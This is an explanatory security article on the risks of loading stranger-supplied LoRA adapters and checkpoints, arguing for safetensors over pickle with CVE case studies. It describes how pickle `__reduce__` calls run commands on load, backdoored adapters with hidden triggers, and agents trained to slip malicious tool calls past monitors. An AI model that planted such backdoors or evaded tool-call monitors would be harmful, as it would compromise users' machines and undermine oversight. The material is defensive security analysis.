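# Security Risks of User-Supplied Model Adapters and the Case for Safetensors over Pickle

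## What adapters and checkpoints are, and who loads them

An adapter is a small set of weights that modifies a larger generative model, the base model, when a program loads the two together. People make adapters so that an image model can draw in a certain style or depict a certain person, or so that a language model does better at a narrow job, and they publish them for others to download. Someone who downloads an adapter can rarely check who trained it or on what. This is a security risk because some file formats allow a weight file to run commands on the computer that opens it, and because weights in any format can make the model behave in ways its user did not ask for. Using the safetensors format instead of the older pickle format removes most of the danger from hidden commands, but it does not prevent bad behaviour caused by the weights.

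### Weights, base models and the LoRA formula

A generative model consists of a program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine what the model produces from a given input. Software keeps them in tensors, multi-dimensional arrays with a fixed shape and number type. A 4,096-by-4,096 table of 32-bit numbers is one tensor, and a large language model has hundreds. A checkpoint is a saved file of model weights, sometimes with training state for resuming an interrupted run. Users of image models often reserve the word for a full model that can generate pictures by itself, unlike an adapter, which needs such a model to work.

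Retraining all of a model's weights for each new purpose produces another file as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) proposed freezing the base weights and training only a small correction to them. This method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), has become the most common kind of adapter. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2025) examined the adapters people had shared for four popular language models and found that LoRA accounted for more than 92% of them for each model.

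For each weight matrix that the adapter changes, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is the base model's matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W and can be added to it. The number r is the rank, a whole number far below d or k that the person training the adapter picks in advance. Together, r and the constant α, written "alpha" in configuration files, determine how strongly the correction counts. B contains only zeros at the start of training, so the correction is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base. Training changes A and B but not W.

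The adapter saves space because A and B are thin. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter stores 131,072 numbers for that matrix, one for every 128 in the original. The limitation is that BA can express only a restricted family of changes. Hu and colleagues guessed that the changes a model needs for a new task mostly fall within such a family. Their experiments supported this, with very low ranks sufficing even for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. With rank 4, and with corrections to only two kinds of matrix, the checkpoint for one customised GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would need about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

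A program can apply the correction in two ways. It can merge the adapter into the base model by computing W′ once and discarding A and B, which produces an ordinary full-size model that runs at the base model's speed. Or it can leave W unchanged and compute the adapter's contribution separately for each input. This takes some extra computation but lets many adapters share one copy of the base model, so hosted services that offer many adapters have good reason to do it.

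### What is on disk

For language models the usual layout comes from PEFT, a software library from Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public site for sharing models. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, saving an adapter produces three files:

- `adapter_model.safetensors` or `adapter_model.bin`, which holds the A and B tensors. The `.bin` version uses pickle.
- `adapter_config.json`, which gives the adapter's type, its rank and alpha, the layers it changes and, usually, the name of the base model.
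- `README.md`, a description for human readers, which the loader does not need.

Each tensor in the weight file has a name that ties it to a place in the base model, such as the query matrix of layer 0. Alpha is stored in the configuration file, so editing that value changes the resulting model without changing the weight file. At minimum, Hugging Face expects the configuration to give the adapter's type and target layers, and it only recommends naming the base model. Other suppliers use the same layout. Thinking Machines' tutorial *lora adapter* converts adapters from the company's training service into a directory containing only a configuration file and a weight file.

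Adapters vary in size. A LoRA for a small language model with 350 million weights takes 6.3 megabytes in an example from Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) found a median adapter file of 160 MiB for base models with eight billion weights, or about 42 million numbers at four bytes each. The median rank across all the adapters in that census was 16, as in the example above.

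Adapters for image models often come as a single safetensors file with no separate configuration. Some training programs write their settings into the file's header. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used this metadata to learn which tool had labelled the training pictures. However, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), which looks for ways to find adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material, gathered metadata for 63,288 image LoRAs and found detailed training records for fewer than a quarter. Even a full record may be false, since whoever made the file can write anything into the header.

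To use any of these files, a program must deserialise it, turning its bytes back into objects in memory. With a safetensors file, the program reads a list of tensor names, types and shapes and then fetches the numbers. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader carries out, so an attacker can write instructions that call functions of their choosing. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes pickle as the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and recommends, among other things, loading models only from trusted users and organisations. That advice is sound for a checkpoint from a well-known laboratory, but it is much harder to follow for adapters, because most of their makers are private individuals the downloader has never heard of.

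### Where adapters come from, and why people try them

People get adapters and checkpoints mainly from general model hubs such as Hugging Face, sites for image models such as CivitAI and the Chinese platform LibLib, and private communities that share files on chat servers. Customers can also upload adapters to hosted services, which then run them.

Nobody seems to have an exact count. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) both put the number of LoRAs on the Hugging Face Hub at "hundreds of thousands", which is rough but probably the best figure for 2026. Kliukovkin's count is narrower but firmer, listing 8,530 repositories tagged as adapters for seven widely used language models on 24 November 2026. Image adapters are at least as plentiful. Wagner and Cetinic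 counted 221,304 adapters, including some that are not LoRAs, and 9,948 full models on CivitAI as of January 2025. *Customization under Fire* (2026) repeats a much larger figure from a cloud company's case study, in which CivitAI trained 868,069 LoRAs a month, but this gives little indication of how many were shared.

In Kliukovkin's census, 1% of the adapters received 30% of the previous month's downloads. An attacker who compromises one popular adapter therefore reaches many people at once. A malicious file that is rarely downloaded may go unexamined for a long time.

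Many shared adapters are also mislabelled or broken without malice. When Liu, Je and colleagues collected working adapters for one Llama model, they excluded files that lacked licence information or safetensors weights. They also had to discard adapters whose matrices did not fit the stated base model or contained absurdly large or invalid numbers. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) searched Hugging Face for adapters for two model families and drew 80 at random. Only 6 passed a check for the intended base model. Two thirds of those that loaded belonged to another base model, partly because the sample came from a keyword search, and many of these would work on the model they were made for. Still, users who often encounter misfiled adapters have little reason to find another one suspicious, and a loader cannot assume that a file matches its description.

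People are more willing to run a stranger's adapter than a stranger's whole model, a contrast Liu and colleagues draw in *LoRATK*. Few people would download a complete language model from an unknown author when tested ones from reputable developers are free. Adapters are quick to download and easy to remove, and several programs let users swap them while the base model stays in memory, so trying ten takes little effort. Often there is also no reputable alternative. Role-players, for example, want a language model to imitate one particular fictional character, and no large company publishes an adapter for each character. The user also keeps a base model from a known developer, which perhaps makes the combination seem more trustworthy than it is.

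On image sites, users choose files even more casually. According to *Customization under Fire*, they go by preview pictures, titles and community ratings, and have no practical way to check whether a file is safe. Graphical programs such as Stable-Diffusion-WebUI and ComfyUI have brought in many users without technical skills, who may not know that some weight file formats are dangerous.

### What the attacker controls

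The threat model assumes that the attacker makes the adapter file and controls its repository, including the configuration, description, preview images and any scripts distributed with the weights. The attacker has no account on the victim's machine and no other access to it. The attack only requires someone to load the file.

Lelle sets out a stricter version for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into weights that appear only when the input contains a trigger. In this version, the attacker chooses the training data and procedure, tests the adapter before release and can publish it under any description, but cannot alter the base model or the victim's software, or insert text into the victim's prompts. The defender can examine the weights and run any tests, but does not know the trigger and has never seen the training data.

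These limits on the attacker hold only if the adapter file contains nothing but numbers. If loading the file can execute commands, the attacker can rewrite the victim's software or replace the base model, and could also read every prompt. Any examination of the weights, including a test for backdoors, can therefore be trusted only if the file format is safe. Otherwise, the attacker may already control the machine running the test.

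### Home users and hosted services

A person who loads a stranger's adapter at home both chooses the file and suffers any harm it does. Malicious code in the file runs with that person's permissions, which on an ordinary computer usually cover private documents and saved logins. If the format is safe but the weights are not, the harm comes through the model's answers, and Liu and colleagues stress in *LoRATK* that a locally hosted model has no outside oversight. The attacker's difficulty is making the adapter attractive enough for somebody to pick it.

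An attacker who targets a hosted service does not need to persuade anyone to load a malicious file. They can sign up as a customer, upload the file and ask the service to load it. The machine that opens the file belongs to the operator, and it may hold other customers' prompts and adapters along with the operator's own credentials. Bad behaviour in the weights is a smaller worry here, because a service that keeps adapters separate applies each one only to the requests that name it. Code that runs during loading is not limited to those requests. A malformed file that crashes the loading process or exhausts its memory also interrupts service for every customer on that machine.

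Services now routinely load adapters on demand. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) analysed a commercial image service with 874 distinct adapters, where 22.3% of requests used at least one. Among open-source engines that serve language models to many users, vLLM and SGLang document ways to load and unload adapters while the engine is running, whereas KServe's documentation describes loading only at start-up. Research on such systems has focused on speed. None of the 62 designs Kliukovkin examined deals with admitting untrusted adapters, although a few papers that Kliukovkin could not obtain in full appear from their abstracts to touch on isolation between customers.

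Operators have one advantage over home users. They can reject any upload that is not in a format they have chosen, and they can check each file before any shared machine opens it. Home users mostly depend on the defaults of whatever program they have installed.

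## In what senses a weight file is executable

People call a weight file executable in three different senses. The file may consist of instructions that the loader carries out. The file, or another one supplied with it, may name code that the loading library then fetches or calls. Or the file may hold only numbers, which still determine what the model does when it runs. Restricting a service to one file format protects it only from the dangers that other formats would bring, so how far that protection goes depends on which sense is meant.

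### Instructions, names and numbers

Pickle is the usual example of a file that consists of instructions. Most of these instructions do the routine work of rebuilding objects, as Qin, Li and colleagues explain in *DITTO* (2026), but those that call functions can let an attacker run commands of their choice on the victim's machine (arbitrary code execution). The commands run during loading, before the user has asked the model for anything.

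Other files contain no instructions, but the library treats some of their text as a reference to code. That code may sit in the same repository as the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines hubs where loading a model can run Python code from its repository, through settings such as `trust_remote_code`. The code may also already be on the victim's machine, as part of Python or an installed library, so the attacker only has to supply its name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found three libraries, from Apple, Salesforce and NVIDIA, in which malicious metadata in a model file could lead to code execution, regardless of the weights.

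A weight file can be compared quite literally to a program, even though it contains only numbers and gives the loader nothing to execute. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads a description of a small task, such as deciding whether a message is urgent, and produces a LoRA adapter and a short written restatement of the task. They call the result a program and compare the unchanging base model that runs it to a computer's processor. In the experiments of *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models wrote the weights of small game-playing networks directly instead of training them. One network had only 815 non-zero weights out of 20,486, and its units worked much like on/off switches.

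These programs do not threaten the computer that runs them, since one produces only a label and the other only a move in a game. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates attacks that take control of the host system from "model-level attacks", which change the model's predictions. Instructions and references to code can give an attacker control of the host, while numbers by themselves affect only the predictions, unless other software acts on the model's output.

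### Code-based and data-based formats

In an earlier paper, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, the same research group (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared how five popular machine-learning libraries save models. It classified the formats by how they represent a model and how much of it they store.

A code-based format, such as pickle, stores a model's code objects directly. A data-based format describes the contents declaratively, for example as named values in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Qin and colleagues use slightly different definitions, in which a data-based format restricts a file to a predefined schema and a code-based format supports instructions for rebuilding complex objects. They classify safetensors and GGUF, a format widely used for language models, as data-based.

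The other distinction is whether a format stores a whole model or only its weights. One call to the library restores a whole model, including the arrangement of its layers. If the file contains only weights, the user needs separate code that defines the model, and the library loads the weights into it.

The two distinctions are independent. A `.keras` file, from the neural-network library Keras, carries a whole model and describes it in JSON. PyTorch can load weights alone from a pickle file with a restricted unpickler, which permits only the functions and types on a fixed list. Safetensors is data-based and carries weights alone, so it gives an attacker the least to exploit.

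Digregorio and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that weights-only sharing has a drawback. The model's architecture, any custom layers and the code that prepares inputs must come separately, so the user has to trust whoever supplies them. For a LoRA this is usually a small problem, because the user's software probably already contains the code for any popular base model. It is more serious when the base model is obscure and its code comes from the same stranger as the adapter.

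### The argument that models are code

When Digregorio and colleagues reported flaws in Keras's "safe mode" setting, Google's security team answered: "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." The team added that a truly safe mode was not really possible in Python. The security policies of TensorFlow and PyTorch also equate running an untrusted model with running untrusted code.

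Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A shared model is a program. TensorFlow, for instance, stores a model as a graph of operations and then executes the graph.
2. Whoever made the file chose the program.
3. The operations available to the program are powerful enough to harm the computer that runs it.
4. Nobody can reliably tell a harmful program from a harmless one by inspecting it beforehand.
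5. Therefore, loading an untrusted model is as dangerous as running untrusted code and calls for the same precautions, above all a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the machine.

The argument holds for TensorFlow graphs. The developers warn that the operations a graph can use are so powerful that users should assume it can execute arbitrary code. They also know of no good way to detect malicious models. Rice's theorem gives a general reason for pessimism about detection, since it shows that no method can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

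The argument is much weaker for a file of weights because it depends on the premise about powerful operations. TensorFlow's developers treat checkpoints differently from graphs, and write that the risk of an untrusted checkpoint depends on the code that uses its values. If a program builds a file path from text in the checkpoint, a malicious checkpoint could make the program read or overwrite a different file. A program that only multiplies and adds the values isn't exposed to this attack. PyTorch's developers rate safetensors as the safest format and the most restricted in what it supports, and they remind users that the trustworthiness of a model "is not binary".

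"Models are code" is good advice about whole models in expressive formats, which the Google team was discussing. Applied to a safetensors adapter, it confuses unpredictable model behavior with the ability to run commands. A stranger chose the adapter's numbers, and nobody can tell from a quick look how the model will behave with them, but it does not follow that the numbers can run a command.

### Is a photograph a program too?

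One objection to calling models code is that a photograph's bytes also determine what the decoder does at each step and which colours appear on the screen. If determining what a program does is enough to make a file executable, every file is executable, and calling a model executable is no reason to treat it with more care than a photograph.

Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”*, argue that "every input is in fact a program for its target", because any input moves the receiving program through a series of states. They give pixel data as an example of input that people wrongly assume is inert. But they do not treat all inputs as equally dangerous, since some are very simple programs that can cause only simple changes. They propose keeping input formats so simple that a checker can establish an input's effects by examining it. Sassaman, Patterson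 and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, state the underlying principle, that a whole system's security depends largely on which computations can occur in it under all possible inputs.

By that standard, photographs and pickle files differ greatly. A correctly written image decoder produces a picture or an error, whatever bytes it receives, so an attacker needs a bug in the decoder to do anything else. Such bugs exist. TensorFlow's developers warn that a malicious video could exploit one to execute code, but they consider PNG, BMP and GIF images safe to accept from untrusted sources, based on the record of the libraries involved. A malicious pickle file can execute code without exploiting a bug, because a pickle loader's normal operation includes calling functions specified in the file.

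Digregorio and colleagues reach a similar view from their study of model formats. They argue that the risk depends on how much a format can express, because greater expressiveness gives an attacker more to work with, whether the file is code-based or data-based. Their example of a restrained design is ONNX, which can carry a whole model but builds it from a limited set of predefined operations. This makes arbitrary code execution unlikely but limits the format's flexibility.

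Weights can implement complex programs. *Loom* (2026) reviews earlier work that includes a seven-layer transformer whose weights implement an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level programming language that web browsers run. An argument that weight files are harmless because they compute only simple things is therefore unlikely to succeed. They are harmless to the host because their results are only numbers or text until another program acts on them. However elaborate its calculations, an adapter cannot open a file unless the surrounding software opens files in response to the model's output.

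For adapters, it matters more what the surrounding program may do with the result. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* apply this to web browsers by calling for a trusted process to manage models, so that an untrustworthy one can reach only the right set of operations.

### Three cases

When software applies a safetensors adapter to an image model, it produces a picture. A malicious adapter author can make that picture offensive or very different from what the description promised, which may harm anyone who sees or publishes it. But the software only displays or saves the picture and never treats it as a command. As long as the program reads the adapter file correctly, loading it is about as dangerous to the computer as opening a photograph.

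Now suppose the adapter is for a language model that works as an agent, carrying out tasks by calling tools, including a shell that runs commands on the user's computer. The file has the same format as before, contains the same kind of matrices and passes the same checks, but the software now executes some of the model's output. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained to slip a malicious tool call in among legitimate ones, and stresses that such a call executes, whereas malicious text does not. An attack on the model can therefore also be an attack on the host, because a change in the model's output can become a command that the host runs. The premise about powerful operations is true of this adapter, although it was false of the image adapter.

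An attacker still gets less from this adapter than from a malicious pickle file, because loading the adapter doesn't run the command. The agent issues the command later, while it is working, and the command runs with the permissions the user gave the agent. This is true whatever the format of the weight file. The command also passes through software that can inspect it, and Pallakonda and colleagues place one of their defences there, a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs.

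The remaining case is a JSON file that names a Python function. JSON holds only text, numbers, true-or-false values and lists or groups of these, and Sassaman and colleagues consider it close to their ideal for exchanging structured data because it is simple to parse. Digregorio and colleagues nevertheless found that the JSON inside a `.keras` file could name a function unrelated to neural networks, and Keras would import and call it while loading the model. The developers later fixed this flaw. Keras parsed the JSON correctly, and the danger arose afterwards, when it ran the named function. For this reason, Digregorio and colleagues say that such files behave like code-based ones.

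Whether a JSON file is dangerous depends on what its names can refer to. A file whose values can only select from a fixed list, such as the layers of a known base model, is a description. But if a value can name any function Python can import, the file is a short program, even though it contains no instructions of its own.

### Matching defences to dangers

A sandbox helps in all three cases, and the developers of TensorFlow and PyTorch both recommend one for untrusted models. It helps least with an agent, which is often useful only if it can reach the user's files and accounts from inside the sandbox. Format restriction, which means accepting only formats that cannot express instructions, is among the strongest of the more specific defences, but like the others it addresses only one of the three ways a file can be executable.

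| What makes the file executable | Defence that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Instructions that the loader carries out | Format restriction, for example accepting only safetensors |
| Names or companion files that lead the library to code | Taking code only from trusted sources, and limiting names to a fixed list |
| Numbers that determine what the model does | Giving the model few permissions, and checking its tool calls before they run |

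## How loading a pickle file can run code

A pickle can make its loader call functions, so the documentation for Python's *pickle* module warns users never to unpickle data that could have come from an untrusted source. Users can easily do so by accident, because files with other names, including some adapters, contain pickles, and programs sometimes open them where users do not expect it.

### The pickle machine

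Python reads pickles with a small interpreter called the pickle machine. Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as a program for this machine. The machine keeps objects in two places, the stack and the memo. The stack is a pile, and instructions can put an object on top or take objects off. The memo is a numbered store from which later instructions can fetch an object again, so the machine builds it only once even if the data refers to it twice. The machine carries out each instruction once, in order, until it reaches `STOP`, then returns the object on top of the stack.

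The routine instructions push a number, a string or an empty list onto the stack, or combine what is already there, for example by storing a value in a dictionary. A file that used only these would be much like JSON. The danger comes mainly from three others:

- `GLOBAL` imports a module, which is a file of Python code, finds a function or class in it by name and pushes that onto the stack. The two names follow the instruction in the file.
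- `STACK_GLOBAL` does the same but takes the two names from the stack.
- `REDUCE` takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and pushes the result.

By default, Python imports any function or class that a pickle names, loading the module first if the program has not already done so.

The pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but `REDUCE` calls ordinary Python functions, which run outside the machine and have none of its limits. Importing can be dangerous even without a call. *Never a dill moment*, an introduction to the problem by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that importing a module runs the code in it.

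A pickle can only name functions that exist on the machine that loads it; it cannot contain functions of its own. Hugging Face explains that this restriction hardly hinders an attacker, because Python includes functions that run text as code. The attacker can therefore include code in the pickle as an ordinary string.

### Why pickles can call functions

Python's developers let pickle files trigger function calls because a program cannot restore some objects just by copying saved values. One example in the documentation is an object that reads a text file line by line. An open file handle works only within the running program, so the pickle stores the file's name and the current line number instead. On loading, the object's own code reopens the file and skips to that line.

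The most general way to do this is to define a `__reduce__` method on the object's class, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. When a program saves an object of that class, pickle calls `__reduce__` and writes the function's name, the arguments and a `REDUCE` instruction into the file. When another program loads the file, the pickle machine calls the function and uses the result as the rebuilt object. Pickle stores only the function's name so that developers can fix a bug in their code and still load objects saved earlier.

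The pickle machine does not check that the function builds an object. An attacker can define a class whose `__reduce__` method names a function that runs system commands. The method runs on the attacker's computer when the attacker saves the file. The victim's computer receives only the function's name and arguments, so the attack works even if the victim does not have the attacker's class.

A loader cannot prevent attacks by blocking all function calls, because harmless files need them too. Even PyTorch's restricted unpickler has to allow the functions that rebuild ordinary tensors.

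### A harmless example, step by step

The pickle traced below calls Python's `print` function, which displays text on the screen. It then returns the string "adapter weights", which stands in for the data the user wanted. The table lists the instructions by name instead of as bytes and shows the top of the stack on the right.

| Instruction | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
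| `GLOBAL` builtins print | Finds the function `print` in the module `builtins` and pushes it | `print` |
| `MARK` | Pushes a marker to show where the arguments begin | `print`, marker |
| `UNICODE` "hello" | Pushes a string | `print`, marker, "hello" |
| `TUPLE` | Packs everything above the marker into a tuple, a fixed sequence of values, and removes the marker | `print`, ("hello",) |
| `REDUCE` | Takes off the tuple and the function, calls `print("hello")` and pushes the result | `None` |
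| `UNICODE` "adapter weights" | Pushes a string | `None`, "adapter weights" |
| `STOP` | Takes off the top object and returns it | `None`, which the machine discards |

The word "hello" appears on the screen when the machine runs `REDUCE`. The `print` function has no result to return, so the machine pushes `None`, Python's value for "nothing", which stays at the bottom of the stack and has no further effect.

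The same instructions could delete a file if they contained a different function name and argument. The pickle machine would process them the same way, because it does not check whether a function is harmless.

### Why checking the loaded object comes too late

A program that loads this file receives the string "adapter weights", with no sign that `print` ran. In a similar demonstration by Hugging Face, a pickle holds a message for a friend and an added call to display some text. The added text appears first, and then the program prints the message unchanged. Trail of Bits did the same with a short list of values.

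Programs often check a loaded adapter, for example to confirm that it contains tensors, that the names match the base model and that the shapes fit. But the load function returns only after `STOP`, so every call in the file has already run before these checks begin. Rejecting the object does not undo the calls. An error does not protect the user either, because the machine carries out the earlier instructions before it reaches the faulty one. Someone who sees an "invalid file" message and deletes the download may already have run the attacker's command.

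Trying the file on a spare computer first is not a reliable test either. Trail of Bits notes that code in a pickle can change the model according to the time of day, the computer's name, its language settings or its network address. A file that behaves well on the spare computer may therefore behave differently on the one where it will be used.

Python's built-in `pickletools` module can inspect a pickle without loading it. Running `python -m pickletools` on a file lists the pickle's instructions without executing them. This command is easy to confuse with `python -m pickle`, which displays a file's contents by loading it and therefore executes any calls it contains.

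### The pickle inside a PyTorch file

PyTorch files usually have names ending in `.pt` or `.pth`, and Hugging Face's libraries use `.bin` for the same kind of file. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), the library's save function has by default written a ZIP archive since version 1.6. The archive contains:

- `data.pkl`, a pickle of the saved object without the bulk of its numbers
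- `data/`, a folder that holds those numbers as raw bytes
- `byteorder` and `version`, two short entries that help the loader read the rest.

Nearly all of an adapter's bytes are in the `data/` folder and contain no instructions. The loader still has to process `data.pkl`, because it records each tensor's name, its shape, and which numbers belong to it. A few lines of instructions in a file of many megabytes are enough for an attack.

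Before version 2.6, PyTorch's `torch.load` function passed this pickle to Python's ordinary unpickler unless the programmer asked for the restricted one. The restricted unpickler has been the default since version 2.6. PyTorch's developers consider this an improvement but not a complete solution, and the function's PyTorch reference page, *torch.load*, still carries a warning never to load data from an untrusted source. The user's installed version of PyTorch determines the outcome in both of the adapter cases that follow.

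### A LoRA that ran a command in ms-swift

ms-swift is a framework for fine-tuning models, which people can operate through a web page. GitLab's *GHSA-r54c-2xmf-2cf3* (2025), a security advisory, describes how someone showed that a LoRA adapter could run a command on a computer using it. They published an adapter on the model hub ModelScope whose `adapter_model.bin` held two entries with names typical of model weights. One was a real tensor of ten random numbers. The other was an object whose `__reduce__` method named a system command, which only created an empty file.

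The person then started a training job in ms-swift that referred to the adapter, and stopped the job after the file had downloaded. They started a second job with the path to the downloaded copy. ms-swift passed the file to `torch.load`, and the command ran. Downloading the file had not run the command, because a pickle can run code only when a program loads it.

The file was a bare pickle, without the ZIP archive that PyTorch normally writes, but `torch.load` still processed it. So a check only for a suspicious `data.pkl` inside an archive would have missed it.

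The attack requires a PyTorch version earlier than 2.6, but ms-swift accepted any version from 2.0 onwards. Users can prevent the attack by installing PyTorch 2.6 or later. GitLab rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists all versions of ms-swift up to 3.6.3 as affected. It names no fixed release, although it links to a change in the ms-swift code. The advisory reports no actual victims, only a demonstration that closely resembles someone trying out a stranger's adapter.

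### Cache files in the PEFT library

The more recent case concerns PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, which normally saves adapters as safetensors. According to release notes republished by Safety, PEFT also adopted restricted loading for its pickle checkpoints before PyTorch made that the default. Two of PEFT's training options did not get this protection.

LoRA-GA and CorDA are ways of choosing the starting values of a LoRA's matrices before training. Each involves a calculation on the base model, and PEFT can save the results in a file for reuse. OSV's *CVE-2026-71281* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that PEFT read these files by calling `torch.load` directly instead of using its own safe loader. A malicious file could therefore run code on the computer preparing to train the adapter.

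This flaw affects people who train adapters with one of the two methods and reuse a cache file that someone else supplied, perhaps through a shared folder. It does not affect people who only download and use a finished adapter. Corgea, a company that sells security software, points out that training machines may also hold access tokens, private datasets and cloud credentials, so a successful attack could do serious damage.

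Calling `torch.load` without the safe setting causes a full, unrestricted load only in PyTorch versions before 2.6, an important condition that the OSV entry leaves out. From version 2.6, PyTorch applies the safe setting when the programmer omits it, as PEFT's developers did. The flaw therefore mainly affects people using older versions, along with anyone who has set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, which restores the old behaviour for calls that omit the setting.

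The public records do not show a fix. Corgea found the same unprotected calls in version 0.20.0 and in the development version after it, although OSV's entry, published on 5 August 2026, gives 0.19.1 as the last affected version. Version 0.20.0 was also released before the flaw became public, since piwheels' *peft*, a list of the library's releases, dates it to 28 July. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-71281* (2026), with data from 3 November 2026, lists no fixed version and no known attacks. Until PEFT's developers announce a fix, it is sensible to use a current PyTorch and to generate cache files instead of accepting them from others. The fix would be small, since the developers need only route these calls through their existing safe loader.

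### Why converting a pickle can be dangerous

Converting pickle adapters to safetensors works well for files from a trusted source, but converting an untrusted file may itself run malicious code, because the converter may have to load the pickle first.

A converter needs the name, shape and number type of every tensor, which a PyTorch file stores in its pickle. The simplest converter calls `torch.load` and writes the resulting tensors to a new file. If the load is unrestricted, any command hidden in the pickle runs on the converter's machine before the new file exists. The new file may still be valid safetensors with no trace of the command, so the command won't run on the machines of people who download it. Code that has taken over the converter can also alter the weights it writes or interfere with other files waiting for conversion.

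This matters most to hosted services. An operator might accept pickles as a convenience and convert them automatically, so that the machines running the models load only safetensors. The attacker's code would then run on the conversion machine. The simplest solution is to refuse pickles and ask customers to convert their files before uploading them, so that any hidden command runs on the customer's computer rather than the operator's.

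Sometimes an operator has no choice, for example when the only copy of a useful adapter is an old pickle. The converter should then use a restricted unpickler and also run in isolation. PyTorch's developers acknowledge that their restricted unpickler does not prevent denial-of-service attacks, which exhaust a machine's resources, and that memory corruption may still be possible. Suitable isolation would include the following:

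- Each file gets a new virtual machine or similarly strong sandbox, which the operator destroys afterwards.
- The sandbox has no network connection, so that code inside it cannot send data out or fetch more code.
- It contains no passwords, access tokens or files belonging to other customers.
- The operator limits its memory, disk space and running time.
- Only the converted file leaves the sandbox, and a strict safetensors reader outside checks it before anything else uses it.

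Trail of Bits raised the same need to keep jobs apart for cloud services that run customers' models.

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *PICKLEBALL* that after converting a model to safetensors, repositories often keep the original pickle file so that older software continues to work. A program that prefers the pickle, or falls back on it when the safetensors file is missing, is still exposed to the same attack.

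### From early warnings to malicious files on hubs

Python's developers knew about the danger long before people shared neural networks in this way. Python 2.2 had a partial safeguard, which refused to call functions not marked as safe for unpickling. Even so, *3.14.6 Security*, a section of Python's manual at the time, advised against unpickling strings of doubtful origin. In January 2003 Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, called unpickling data from an untrusted source "insane" in *new features for 2.3?* (van Rossum, 2003), a post to a developers' mailing list, and proposed removing the safeguard.

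*PEP 307* (van Rossum and Peters, 2003) explains why Python 2.3 dropped pickle's safety checks and relied on a warning instead. Nobody had done the thorough review needed to show that the checks worked, and known bugs made them easy to get around. Van Rossum and Peters thought it better for people to know that a format was insecure than to trust untested protection.

In *Sour Pickles*, a paper for the Black Hat security conference, Slaviero (2011) described meeting developers who did not know about the problem or did not believe that anyone could alter their pickles. Simple examples of attacks were already public, and Slaviero added a systematic guide and tools. Trail of Bits later applied the idea to machine learning with a PyTorch model that, when loaded, listed the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server. PyTorch's maintainers replied that users were responsible for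 making sure a model was trustworthy.

*BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki's announcement of PyTorch's new default, cited an intern at ByteDance who had attacked large training jobs partly by putting malicious code into checkpoints. Knowing where a file came from would have been little help, because the attacker was an insider.

Attackers have also uploaded malicious pickles to public hubs. Kellas and colleagues report that pickles on Hugging Face have collected identifying details about the victim's system, stolen credentials and opened reverse shells, which give an attacker a command line on the victim's computer. Almost all the malicious models found there used pickle. They cite an earlier study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year. These findings cover models of all kinds, so they do not show how often attackers have used adapters.

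Pickle also remained common in March 2025, when about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle and 21% offered their models only in that format. Kellas and colleagues reported more than 2.1 billion monthly downloads of repositories containing pickles. This overstates how many people loaded one, since about 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors.

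## Scanners, allowlists and safe-loading settings

Many models exist only as pickles, so people who need one cannot protect themselves by choosing another format. They can scan the file before loading it, or load it with a program that restricts what a pickle can do. Both methods check the functions named in the file against a list of either forbidden or permitted functions.

### Denylists and allowlists

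A denylist scanner reads a pickle without carrying out its instructions and searches it for functions on a list of dangerous ones. If it finds any, it marks the file as suspicious or unsafe. An allowlist loader, such as PyTorch's restricted unpickler, carries out the instructions but stops with an error when one refers to a function or type not on a list of permitted ones.

A denylist can never be complete, because a pickle can name any function on the computer that loads it. Python comes with thousands of functions, and every installed library adds more. The people who maintain a denylist would have to examine all of them, including those in libraries they have never heard of, and repeat the work with each new release. They could not judge a function by its name or purpose alone, since many ordinary functions also run other programs or write files. They also could not leave the job to software,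 because Rice's theorem rules out a method that judges every function correctly. Any dangerous function they overlook passes the scan without a warning.

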